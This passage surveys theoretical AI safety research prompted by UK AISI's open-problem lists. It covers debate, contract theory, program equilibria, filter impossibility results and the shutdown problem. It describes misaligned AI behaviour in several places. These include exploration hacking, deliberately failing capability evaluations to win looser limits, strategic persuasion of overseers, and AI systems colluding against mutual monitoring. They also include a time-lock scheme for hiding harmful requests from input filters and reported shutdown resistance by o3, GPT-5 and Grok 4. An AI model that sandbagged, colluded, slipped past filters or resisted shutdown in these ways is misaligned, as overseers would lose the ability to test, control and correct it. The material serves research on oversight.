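The algorithm acts only on inputs within a distance of ln T of the most familiar one, where T is the number of rounds (ln T is about 14 for a million rounds). It divides this region into small cells and stops acting in a cell once the data show with high confidence that acting there does harm. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed source, average regret approaches zero.

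The agent still learns from bad outcomes, so its early mistakes must be survivable. Doing nothing must also be safe, which is plausible for a research assistant but not for a car on a motorway. AISI wants systems that can abstain while their overseers still learn as much as possible. Liaw and Plaut's agent learns nothing when it abstains, whereas an agent with a mentor gets advice on the inputs it finds unfamiliar. Asking a mentor, where one is available, is therefore the better answer to AISI's question.

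### Limiting the damage

All these theorems assume that the agent follows the algorithm, but a deceptive model could avoid asking for help. Developers could run the familiarity test outside the model and block any action that the mentor had not taken in a similar situation. The limit on the risk added by each mistake would then hold regardless of the model's goals, but the limit on the number of mistakes would not. With one-dimensional inputs, a million rounds and L = 1, the 2024 algorithm's threshold allows each mistake to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk, so a thousand deliberate mistakes could still add almost 10%.

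More generally, if no failure can do more than h in harm, and harms add up, then a 1 − ε guarantee limits total harm over T decisions to εTh, even if the system chooses where to fail. For ε = 0.001, a million decisions and a cap of £10 per failure, that is £10,000. But failures may do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. A thousand changes to a codebase could each look trivial and together open a security hole. A useful theorem would have to limit the combined harm from a sequence of failures, which is why Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre between tasks.

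AISI also asks for bounds that connect an attacker's influence to the severity of the result, which could range from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a hundredfold overdose. It leaves theorists to decide how to measure both.

### Screening actions before the system takes them

Online training corrects a system after it has acted. AISI asks whether something similar could work on candidate actions, before the system carries one out. A screener S could offer either of two guarantees:

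- **Average case.** S accepts at most a δ share of the harmful actions drawn from some distribution.
- **Worst case.** For every harmful action, S accepts it with probability at most δ.

Only the worst-case version helps against a system that searches for actions the screener misjudges. The protocol by Li and colleagues might work here, because its guarantee holds for each question separately. In it, Alice would have to defend the claim that an action is safe.

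This would require that safe actions have arguments within the sensitivity limit and that people judge the final sub-claims correctly. Screening a million actions would also take 293 million human checks, at the 293 checks per claim in the earlier example. Developers would probably screen only actions that look high-stakes, but a system could then try to make a dangerous action look routine.

### When the judge is wrong

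Debate also depends on human judges, whose biases can cause systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving gives a formal version of the assumption that judges are wrong on a small, unknown share of questions:

P_{x∼μ}[the judge is wrong about x] ≤ ε,

where μ is some distribution of questions. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob can overrule the judge within limits:

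1. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most an ε share of questions, measured by μ, as unreliable.
2. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Irving states without proof that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any ε fraction of questions.

Suppose the claim is that most of 99 papers support some conclusion, with one question per paper. If μ gives the questions equal weight and ε is 5%, Bob can change up to four answers. If the judge would find 66 papers in favour, at least 62 remain after Bob's changes, and Alice wins. If the judge would find 52, Bob can reduce the number to 48 and reverse the overall result, so the protocol should report uncertainty.

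The result depends heavily on μ. If μ covers a million questions that people ordinarily face, Bob can mark 50,000 of them, including all 99, which defeats every argument about these papers. The commenter Wei Dai raised a similar objection. Developers could instead measure errors over the questions that trained debaters put to judges, since they can observe those questions. But debaters may learn to ask strange questions, and it is harder to believe that people get 95% of those right.

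Bob's rule is also too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking a fresh copy of Cliff about each question. The judge can test Cliff on random questions from μ to check that he does not mark too many. However, Cliff has to plan for the whole debate in advance. Irving would prefer to build the rule during the debate, but does not know how, because different branches may lead to the same question. He tentatively expects that something useful will remain true for debaters with limited computing power.

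Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that teams of experts could spend longer on some questions. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly. The second method would find the most caution that still allows progress, which may be less than developers need.

A 2026 theorem by Chen, Kalai and Xi uses a closely related condition. Their protocols for a single prover work if a computation's result stays correct despite wrong answers to an ε share of its questions. The theorem assumes that the wrong answers come from a lying prover and that the human oracle is always right. But a computation that tolerates wrong answers to a 2ε share could handle both an ε share of lies and an ε share of human errors, if both are measured over the questions it actually asks. This applies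 only to computations that someone can fully describe in advance, so it does not settle Irving's question about debate.

### When training stops somewhere else

The theorem on prover-estimator debate applies only to approximate equilibria. Training may instead stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps either debater but a large one would. AISI asks whether learning theory can detect this, and whether some critical learning rate guarantees convergence to an honest equilibrium.

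If one debater's gain is the other's loss, and u(A, B) is A's average payoff, the distance from equilibrium is

max_{A′} u(A′, B) − min_{B′} u(A, B′).

The gap is the most that either debater could gain by changing its strategy while the other's stays fixed, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Developers can look for a gap by freezing one debater and training the other further. If the trained debater's win rate rises from 50% to 62%, the gap is at least 12 percentage points and the pair was not at equilibrium. If the win rate doesn't improve, training may have failed to find a better strategy that exists. These experiments therefore give a lower bound on the gap, whereas a safety case needs an upper bound.

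A model might also hide the gap through exploration hacking, in which it avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a particular counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing the model with the best of many attempts by a trusted one. If the trusted model's best attempts would win 75% of debates and the trained model wins only 60%, the trained model is getting less reward than it could. They list several other ideas, including training a separate model to predict the returns from further exploration, but say that nobody yet knows how to get a guarantee. They are still optimistic, because checking whether a model is forgoing reward does not require a definition of scheming.

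Li and colleagues cite 2023 work on convergence by Chen and others, whose algorithms efficiently learn the equilibrium of a debate game even when the number of strategies is exponential. These algorithms were designed for the purpose, so the result does not show that ordinary neural-network training will converge. Li and colleagues' own protocol makes the problem easier because a fixed program can play Bob, so developers would not have to keep two learners in balance. Alice could still get stuck or hold back.

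## Questions put to economists and game theorists

Economists have long studied people who hold back, such as workers who hide how fast they can work so that nobody raises their targets. UK AISI's list for economists likewise treats an AI system as an agent that has private information and may be able to do things its principal, the developer, has never thought of. The list has 14 questions: five on what an AI would choose to reveal, three on incentives that hold up against unknown actions, two on limited rationality and four on collusion and commitment.

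According to *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explained reward hacking in 2019 by treating the reward as an incomplete contract.

An AI also differs from a human employee in several ways. A developer can retrain a model to change its preferences after seeing what it does, which may give the model a reason to hide its goals. The developer can also choose what the model remembers, which UK AISI calls "memory design". Other AI systems may be able to read the model's code and check its promises before relying on them. Rewards are numbers in a training run, so doubling them costs no money.

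### A contract that survives unknown actions

Suppose a principal knows of one action the agent can take, which produces 100 on average and costs the agent 9. If that were the agent's only option, the principal could offer it 9% of the output and keep 91. But the agent may also be able to produce nothing at no cost. With a 9% share, it nets zero either way, so the principal has no guarantee of getting anything.

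A 30% share is much safer. The known action then earns the agent 30 − 9 = 21, so it will choose another action only if that earns at least 21. Costs cannot be negative, so the other action must produce at least 21/0.3 = 70. The principal keeps 70% of that, or at least 49. In general, a share α guarantees

(1 − α)(100 − 9/α),

which is largest when α = 0.3. A 20% share guarantees 44, and a 40% share guarantees 46.5. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) gives the general theorem, which Carroll proved in 2015. If the principal knows only some of the agent's actions, no contract has a better worst case than the best fixed share.

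The theorem assumes that no action can badly harm the principal. AISI wants to drop this assumption because an AI might be capable of something like corporate sabotage. Suppose the agent has an unknown action that produces 71 at no cost but also does damage H that the contract does not measure. The agent would choose this action to earn 21.3 instead of 21, leaving the principal with 49.7 − H. The principal's guarantee falls from 49 to 49 − H, and if H has no limit, there is no guarantee.

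Changing the share does not help, because H is subtracted from the guarantee whatever the share is. The principal has to limit the harm itself, which will often make the agent less useful. Suppose H could be as much as 40, which leaves a guarantee of 9. A sandbox would limit the harm to 10 but also cut the output of the known action from 100 to 64. The best share is then 37.5%, and the guarantee is 25 − 10 = 15, so the sandbox is worth using. AISI asks which mechanism is best in general when the principal has to trade the probability of harm against usefulness.

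A brief search in early December 2026 found no direct answer. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) leaves robustness to unknown actions for future work. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) comes closer to the trade-off. In its model, a designer lets an AI decide whom to treat but doesn't know whether the AI shares the designer's aims. The designer can fix the share of people in each group that the AI may treat, and can restrict what it learns about them. The paper shows which combinations of best-case and worst-case results are achievable. A cautious designer delegates only cases with very uncertain outcomes, while one who accepts more risk also delegates more predictable ones. But the harm a misaligned AI does in this model, treating the wrong people, is a danger the designer already knows about.

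AISI also asks which of an AI's actions a contract can cover. Bergemann and colleagues sort the possibilities by what the designer can measure. A designer who can measure both the AI's action and the state of the world exactly can obtain ideal behaviour. Rewards are useless if the designer can measure neither. A designer who can measure only the state can reward honest forecasts but learns nothing about the AI's goals.

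Another question on the list is whether developers should make agents short-sighted, since seizing power usually means giving something up now for a later gain. A plan that gives up 1 unit of value today to gain 10 units after ten steps appeals only to an agent that discounts each step by less than about 21%. The same threshold applies to a useful investment with the same loss and gain, so short-sightedness also makes an agent less useful.

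### What an AI chooses to reveal

How much a developer can learn from a misaligned AI depends on whether the AI can lie, withhold evidence or design the test. AISI points economists to a standard model for each case.

In *cheap talk*, messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff, and nobody can check them. Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, only the AI knows the figure, and the AI wants people to spend 0.1 more than that. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, the AI cannot credibly state the exact figure, because it would always exaggerate. It can credibly convey only whether the figure is above or below 0.3. If it wanted people to overspend by 0.25 or more, nothing it said would be credible.

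In models of *disclosure*, the AI can withhold evidence but not forge it. Suppose the AI has a safety score from 1 to 10. A system with a 10 will show it, so silence implies a score of 9 or less. A system with a 9 will then show its score too, and so on down to 1. This reasoning only works if the developer knows the AI has a score to show.

In *persuasion*, the AI has more power because it designs the test. Suppose 30% of its plans are safe, and the developer approves any plan that is at least 50% likely to be safe. An AI that wants as many approvals as possible will choose a test that passes every safe plan and three in seven of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 plans, 60 pass, and only half of those are safe.

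AISI asks whether a developer could get more information out of such a sender. In this example, the developer could commit to approving only plans that are at least 90% likely to be safe. The AI's best test would then pass only one in 21 unsafe plans. The commitment would be hard to keep, because a plan that is 60% likely to be safe would still look worth approving.

Some forecasts change the event they predict. Suppose an AI estimates the chance of a bank run, and its penalty is the square of its error. If it says 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it says 99%, they panic and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected penalty is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second, so the AI does better by causing the run. AISI asks what developers should reward instead. In 2017 work that AISI cites, Armstrong and O'Rorke suggested scoring only predictions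 that nobody reads, which removes the incentive to influence events. But the developer then learns what would happen without the forecast, which may not be what happens once people see it.

A model that expects retraining has a further reason to hide its goals. One response is for the developer to use its control over the model's memory. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen), which AISI cites, studies an AI that cannot tell tests from real tasks and does not remember earlier tests, so it has to behave the same way on every task. Suppose the AI misbehaves with probability q on each task, the tests catch every misdeed, and the developer deploys only systems that pass. The probability that the AI passes nine tests and then misbehaves on the real task is (1 − q)⁹q, which is at most 3.9%. With 99 tests, the maximum is 0.4%.

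The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024) gives the general result that, with enough tests, a developer can screen out misaligned systems or discipline their behaviour as effectively as it wants. Realistic tests are hard to create. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can distinguish evaluations from real use much better than chance.

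### The Bergemann–Morris project

UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), posted on the Alignment Forum, cites two papers by Bergemann and Morris. Thirteen months later, on 2 September 2026, they released *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, written with Andrew Koh of Columbia and Google DeepMind on an Alignment Project grant. According to *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, in the newsletter Knowledge Problem, the paper went viral on social media, which is rare for mechanism design.

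Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer knows neither what the AI wants nor what it can do. They treat an evaluation as a report by the AI about itself. A model can fail a test on purpose, but it cannot pass a test that is too hard for it. They prove a version of the revelation principle, a standard result in economics. If a designer can achieve an outcome with some set of rules, the designer can also achieve it with rules under which the AI reports truthfully and then does as the designer recommends. Those rules have to deter combined cheating, such as failing a test to get more access and then misusing that access.

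In the main example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the AI observes. The AI's preferred action is higher by a bias b, and the designer can cap its actions. If the designer knew b, the best cap would be 1 − b, or the AI's own limit if that were lower. Suppose a weak model cannot go above 0.6 and has a bias of 0.1, while a strong one can reach 1 and has a bias of 0.5. The ideal caps are 0.6 for the weak model and 0.5 for the strong one, so the strong model can gain a looser cap by failing the evaluation. If the two are equally likely, the designer can do no better than cap both at 0.6, which makes the evaluation useless.

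If the strong model's bias were 0.1 and the weak one's 0.3, the ideal caps would be 0.9 and 0.6, and the strong model would have no reason to pretend to be weak. This matters for AI companies that tie restrictions to capability test results, because a policy that gives models more freedom for low scores rewards them for failing deliberately.

The project also analyzes weak systems that supervise strong ones. A monitor that cannot do the task may still be able to tell how biased the strong AI is, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but the monitor may be biased too. The human could let it approve or reject the strong AI's work, restrict the AI's actions or set the AI's rewards. More control never hurts the monitor, but it may hurt the human. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the strong AI's is either 0 or 0.3. By Bergemann and colleagues' formulas, simple approval is best for the human if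 the chance of the larger bias is below about 9%. Above about 12%, it is best to let the monitor set the rewards.

The human can do better still by giving the monitor a menu of reward schedules, each of which cancels out one level of bias. Each schedule also offers a reward for an extreme action, which attracts the strong AI only if the monitor has picked the wrong schedule. The monitor dislikes extreme actions so much that it picks the right schedule, and the strong AI then does exactly what the human wants. The human needs to know only a limit on the monitor's bias.

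This approach is elegant, but it relies on the threat that a powerful AI will do something extreme. If the monitor mistakenly underestimates the bias by 0.01, the strong AI takes the extreme action in 1% of cases.

A designer with several AI systems can score each one on how well its report predicts the others' reports. The designer loses nothing by giving larger rewards, so it can increase them until no system gains by lying. If different types of system always have different beliefs about the others, the designer can use this method to get any behaviour the systems are capable of. But honesty is only one possible equilibrium, and the systems might coordinate on another. Bergemann and colleagues leave the design of rules that would deter collusion to later work.

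### Programs that read each other's code

AISI's questions about collusion include ten open problems from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022). The problems concern games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two AI systems that are meant to report each other's misconduct may be in this position, and cooperation between them would then be collusion.

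Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. Critch and colleagues study a more flexible program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no opponent can exploit it.

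Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough, although each must first prove that the other will cooperate, which seems to create an endless loop. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what the programs would do, around 95% expected them to defect.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that DUPOC cooperates with its copy. If P has a short enough proof, DUPOC will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length ensures that both programs find a proof. By the same logic, the friendlier-looking CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, defects against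 its own copy.

In November 2026 Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, made progress on four of the ten problems, using one particular proof system:

| Problem | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | What happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD? | DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates |
| 5 | What happens when CUPOD meets a program that cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's? | Reduced to questions about what the proof system can prove about its own consistency |
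| 6 | What happens when DUPOC meets DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's defection? | Both defect |
| 9 | Can a program with limited computing power cooperate only with opponents that provably cooperate with it but defect against a constant defector? | Yes |

Duclaux and colleagues solved the third problem with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves against each other, and since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC must be the one that defects. Critch and colleagues had considered this argument but pointed out that the swap does not apply inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues avoided this objection by building a proof system in which the two moves play symmetric roles, so their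 answer may not hold for every proof system.

They also found a mistake in an exercise that Critch and colleagues had marked "easy". The published answer was that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but with a large enough proof budget, DIMCID defects against everyone. A proof that DIMCID will defect makes "if I cooperate, you defect" automatically true, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. AI agents wrote most of the Lean formalisation, which is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months.

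The other six problems include finding a more direct proof of Löb's theorem, designing programs for games with three moves, and determining when a population containing DUPOC will evolve to reward cooperation that others can verify. Duclaux and colleagues gathered some evidence on the last problem by simulating populations of eight programs from 1,000 random starting points. In 955 runs, the survivors were DUPOC, a constant cooperator and a tit-for-tat program, which all cooperate with one another.

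Real AI systems seldom have access to each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with partial information. They proved that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. Two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore defect. In their experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. This partly answers AISI's question about how visible AI systems should be to one another. Developers who rely on systems to check each other therefore have a reason to make them readable to people but not to other AI systems.

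### Do trained models respond to incentives?

All these results assume that an AI pursues its goals fairly rationally. A trained model might instead follow habits from training and ignore a change in its rewards. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on contracts for long-lived personal AI agents, argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. Developers should therefore measure whether an agent responds to a contract instead of assuming that it does.

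Bergemann and colleagues reply that their theory does not require an AI to have real desires. Economists can analyse auctions without knowing how bidders' brains work, and any system that chooses consistently behaves as if it were maximising something. They cite evidence that larger models make more consistent choices. They also argue that selection can produce strategic-looking behaviour without planning. If developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the misbehaviour that remains will be the kind they fail to detect. But they concede that a model's measured preferences can depend on the prompt, which makes it hard to design one set of incentives for every use.

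AISI's list also includes limited rationality. AISI asks whether behavioural economics could predict what powerful systems will do, and what "more capable" should mean when weaker systems supervise stronger ones. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies one form of limited rationality, in which the agent has a mistaken picture of how the world works. The principal learns about that picture by offering different contracts. The agent is still assumed to have stable goals.

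Some guarantees still hold, in weaker form, when the agent is slightly irrational. In the 30% share example, suppose the agent sometimes settles for up to 3 less than it could earn. It still earns at least 18, so its action produces at least 60, and the principal keeps at least 42 instead of 49. If the agent ignored its earnings altogether, the contract would guarantee the principal nothing.

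## Impossibility results and what they rule out

Impossibility theorems depend on their assumptions as much as guarantees do, so a good one can show theorists which assumption to give up. AISI asks for such theorems about games between a strong prover and a weak verifier. It wants problems for which the verifier provably cannot guarantee safety, provided that these "correspond to problems we want solved in deployment scenarios".

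Research on single provers shows how a negative result can guide later work. No efficient interactive proof covers every computation that consults an oracle, so Chen, Kalai and Xi designed protocols for restricted cases. The lower bound on human checks in debate, undetectable backdoors and the distortion in preference training are also negative results.

### Filters weaker than the model

Companies often screen a model's inputs and outputs with separate programs that use less compute than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters cannot protect every model.

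Their main theorem is about prompts. A harmless program G writes varied, ordinary prompts, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them. The filter's developers can query the model while they train the filter, but the filter runs much faster than the model. For every such G, there are an attacker G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′ such that:

- prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful answers;
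- no filter much faster than M′ can tell those prompts from G's.

G′ hides a harmful request in the wording of a harmless prompt. Whenever G would choose at random between two equally likely words, G′ can use the choice to send one bit of an encrypted message. Encrypted bits look random, so the prompts from G′ look like those from G. M′ recovers these choices from the prompt, decrypts the message and carries out the request.

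The key is the solution to a *time-lock puzzle*, which takes a set amount of time to solve unless you created it. The puzzle is to find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, the product of two secret primes. As far as anyone knows, someone without the primes has to square r, then square the result, and so on t times. If r = 2, n = 77 and t = 10, ten squarings give a remainder of 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace the exponent, 1,024, with its remainder when divided by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. For a 2,048-bit n and a t of one trillion, this shortcut takes only a few thousand multiplications. G′ uses the shortcut, and M′ has enough time for all t squarings, but the filter does not.

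The theorem depends on the gap in computing time, since a filter with as much time as M′ could solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues reply that developers with such a powerful filter might as well use it instead of the model. But repeated squaring takes time but not intelligence, so a simple program could do it if its developers knew what to look for.

The proof also requires a model that decodes hidden requests. Ball and colleagues concede that this requirement may be contrived, but point out that an apparently contrived flaw in Ethereum contracts let thieves take more than $60 million in 2016. In other versions of the theorem, the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. No polynomial-time filter can stop these attacks, but they require someone to build such a model.

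A filter could also reword every prompt, which would scramble the hidden message. Ball and colleagues prove that this defense fails if a watermark can survive the rewording, because an attacker can hide the message the same way the watermark is hidden. Aaronson wants a watermark that attaches to the ideas in a text. If someone found one, it might therefore help attackers get past filters.

M′ answers the hidden request openly, so a filter on its outputs might still catch it. The theorem on output filters uses a different M′. For every model M, there is a definition of harm and a model M′, about as fast as M, that produces harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from M's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. M′ hides a puzzle in its output, and the output counts as harmful if the puzzle's solution is a harmful message. The puzzle takes exponentially long to solve,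 so no accomplice could read the message without extra information. The theorem does not apply to harm that someone can recognise in a reasonable time, which is the kind most filters are meant to catch.

Ball and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate an AI system's intelligence from its judgment, and they use this to argue against Bengio's plan for Scientist AI to act as a guardrail. But their theorems show only that weaker filters cannot protect every possible model, whereas a developer needs a filter for one particular model.

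Gluch, Goldwasser, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum come from cryptography and complexity theory, and Sarah Ball and Frauke Kreuter come from statistics. AISI's list is very unlikely to have prompted their paper, since both appeared in July 2025. Developers continued to work on filters after the paper appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, presents filters meant for production use.

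### How much agents must communicate to agree

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a conversation in which N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents succeed if, on every objective, any two agents' expected scores are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. The agents are honest and perfectly rational, but they start with different beliefs.

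Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, any protocol needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. Roughly, two agents need log₂(1/ε) bits to agree on a number to within ε, and in the worst case every pair has to do this separately for every objective.

Nayebi's bound is small for realistic numbers. Ignoring constants, ten agents trying to agree on five objectives to within 0.01 need about 3,300 bits, or some 400 characters of text. A thousand agents with a million objectives need about 0.8 terabytes, which would fit on a laptop. Nayebi calls encoding all human values "inherently intractable", but the theorem supports this only if the number of values is exponentially large, for example if each state of the world needs its own objective. No theorem establishes that there are that many human values.

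A second bound is more worrying:

M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. If 50 yes-or-no facts describe the world, D is about 10¹⁵. This bound applies only to protocols in which the agents first reconcile their beliefs in a particular way, and in which each bit changes the likelihoods by at most a constant factor. If the agents start with the same beliefs, ν is zero and the large term disappears.

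Nayebi also shows that agreement is always possible, with a number of messages proportional to D. For agents with limited computing power, he gives an upper limit on the number of steps one protocol takes. In an example with two agents and very loose tolerances, that limit exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, though a better protocol might need far fewer steps.

Nayebi proves a lower bound for agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If their beliefs differ only about a state with probability ν, they need about 1/ν samples to find it. For ν = e⁻⁵⁰, that is about 5 × 10²¹. He concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable". However, agents whose beliefs differ by only e⁻⁵⁰ expect almost identical average scores, so they meet any ordinary tolerance without finding the state. The rare state matters only if it is so harmful that an average score does not reflect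 the danger. The bound also assumes that sampling is the only way to find such states, and ARC's work on low-probability estimation is an attempt to avoid relying on sampling.

According to Nayebi, alignment is feasible if people settle on a few objectives, exploit the structure of the task and focus on the states that matter for safety. In his next paper, he follows this advice and looks for a small set of values that would keep an AI system under human control.

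AISI recommends Nayebi's work to theorists who want entirely new approaches, but the first version of his paper came out in February 2025, before the lists. Nayebi works on machine learning and neuroscience at Carnegie Mellon University. His framework extends a 2005 paper by Aaronson on the complexity of reaching agreement, and he posted his own paper to an online series for complexity theorists.

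### Agents that interfere with an off switch

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who came to the shutdown problem through a contest rather than an open-problem list, wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out Thornley's first theorem, in which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one, and if it prefers what happens after a press, it will try to cause one.

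Suppose an agent is writing a report, and shutdown would leave the report unfinished. The chance of shutdown is 10% if the agent does nothing, 1% if it blocks the shutdown button and 90% if it presses the button itself, so its chances of finishing are 90%, 99% and 10%. An agent that prefers finished reports, and prefers better chances of getting what it wants, will block the button.

Thornley makes six assumptions, most of them standard, such as that preferences are transitive. The most questionable is that the agent does not care about interfering with the button as such. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. An AI system could similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. This alone would not solve Thornley's problem, because an agent that obeys every request may still try to prevent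 people from making one. The agent would also need to be averse to interfering, and developers would have to define interference broadly enough to include flattering the person next to the button.

Another possible solution is an agent with no preference between the finished and half-finished reports, but ordinary indifference fails once finished reports differ in quality. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the two but prefers a finished report with good charts to one without. It must then prefer the report with charts to the half-finished one, and it will block the button to get it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the trade-off that Thornley's theorems show: discriminating between options and being patient make an agent useful, but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. For example, suppose finishing is worth 100 units more than not finishing, and blocking the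 button raises the chance of finishing from 90% to 99%, a gain of 9 units. A patient agent would give up as much as 9 units now to block the button, whereas one that halves the value of future rewards would give up at most 4.5.

Thornley therefore proposed *incomplete preferences*. The agent ranks two outcomes only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. It can still prefer a finished report with charts to one without. But it neither prefers a finished report to one left half-finished by an earlier shutdown nor regards them as equally good, and adding charts does not change that. The agent so never meets the condition in the first theorem. This leaves the problem of how it should choose between options it cannot rank. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance.

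These theorems influenced later research. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon look for conditions under which it is always worse for an agent to block a wanted shutdown or cause an unwanted one. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of one good can outweigh another. In March 2026 Vincent Conitzer proposed building an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off.

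Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts from a different theorem. An agent that maximises its total reward will stay on and tamper with the reward if being off earns nothing, some catastrophes earn a positive reward by mistake, and tampering earns more than any honest action. To prevent this, Nayebi proposes scoring five things in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

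He presents this as an alternative to a single reward, but the agent still maximises one number, a weighted sum of the five scores. In a simple case, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy his conditions for a single decision. The important change is that the agent scores higher by waiting than it could by doing the task without permission, and that designers fix the scores in advance.

The theorem for repeated decisions gives a guarantee only for extremely short-sighted agents. Let γ be the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today. The theorem requires the smallest safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the total weight. That margin is at most the fourth weight, and the total is more than four times the fourth weight, so γ has to be below 1/9.

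Trained models may not behave like the agents in these theorems. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told 13 models that their next command would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Another team eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. In these tests, resistance depended heavily on the instructions, which Thornley's theoretical model does not include.

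### No checker works for every program

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Nayebi applies the same idea to AI safety. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P and does something catastrophic if P ever stops. A checker that could determine whether any agent will ever misbehave could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

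This proof applies only to a checker that handles every agent, looks arbitrarily far ahead and always gives the right answer. Dropping any one of these requirements removes the obstacle. Compilers, for example, reject programs that they cannot show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly.

Developers can choose to build agents that a program can check, although Nayebi doubts that people will restrict themselves to such agents. For example, they could run an inscrutable agent inside a small program that stops after a million steps and blocks everything except ten approved commands. A checker then needs to examine only the small program. This guarantees that the agent uses only those commands, but not that the commands are harmless. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a more ambitious attempt to make systems checkable by design.

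Nayebi prefers to limit how many steps ahead the checker looks, and states that a fast randomised algorithm can then decide whether the chance of misbehaviour is exactly zero. This claim is almost certainly too strong, because an agent could draw random bits and misbehave only if they satisfy a particular logical formula. Deciding whether that can ever happen is as hard as any problem in NP, and few complexity theorists believe such problems have fast randomised algorithms. Random tests can, however, rule out frequent failures. If an agent misbehaves in at least 1% of runs, 459 independent runs will reveal it with 99% probability.

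Undecidability results did little to change the direction of research, because people who verify software have worked around Rice's theorem for decades. Nayebi also proves that no scalable oversight protocol can certify an arbitrary agent as safe forever. This result doesn't count against debate, because a debate judge has to assess one answer at a time.

### Papers that conclude alignment is impossible

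Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The argument mixes theorems with interpretations of them:

| Claim | Mathematical support | What the conclusion adds |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete | A worst-case result about very flexible systems | That developers cannot build systems that are easier to check |
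| Safe policies have measure zero, so a random policy is almost never safe | A theorem about rules that depend on information missing from the training data | That training cannot find a safe policy |
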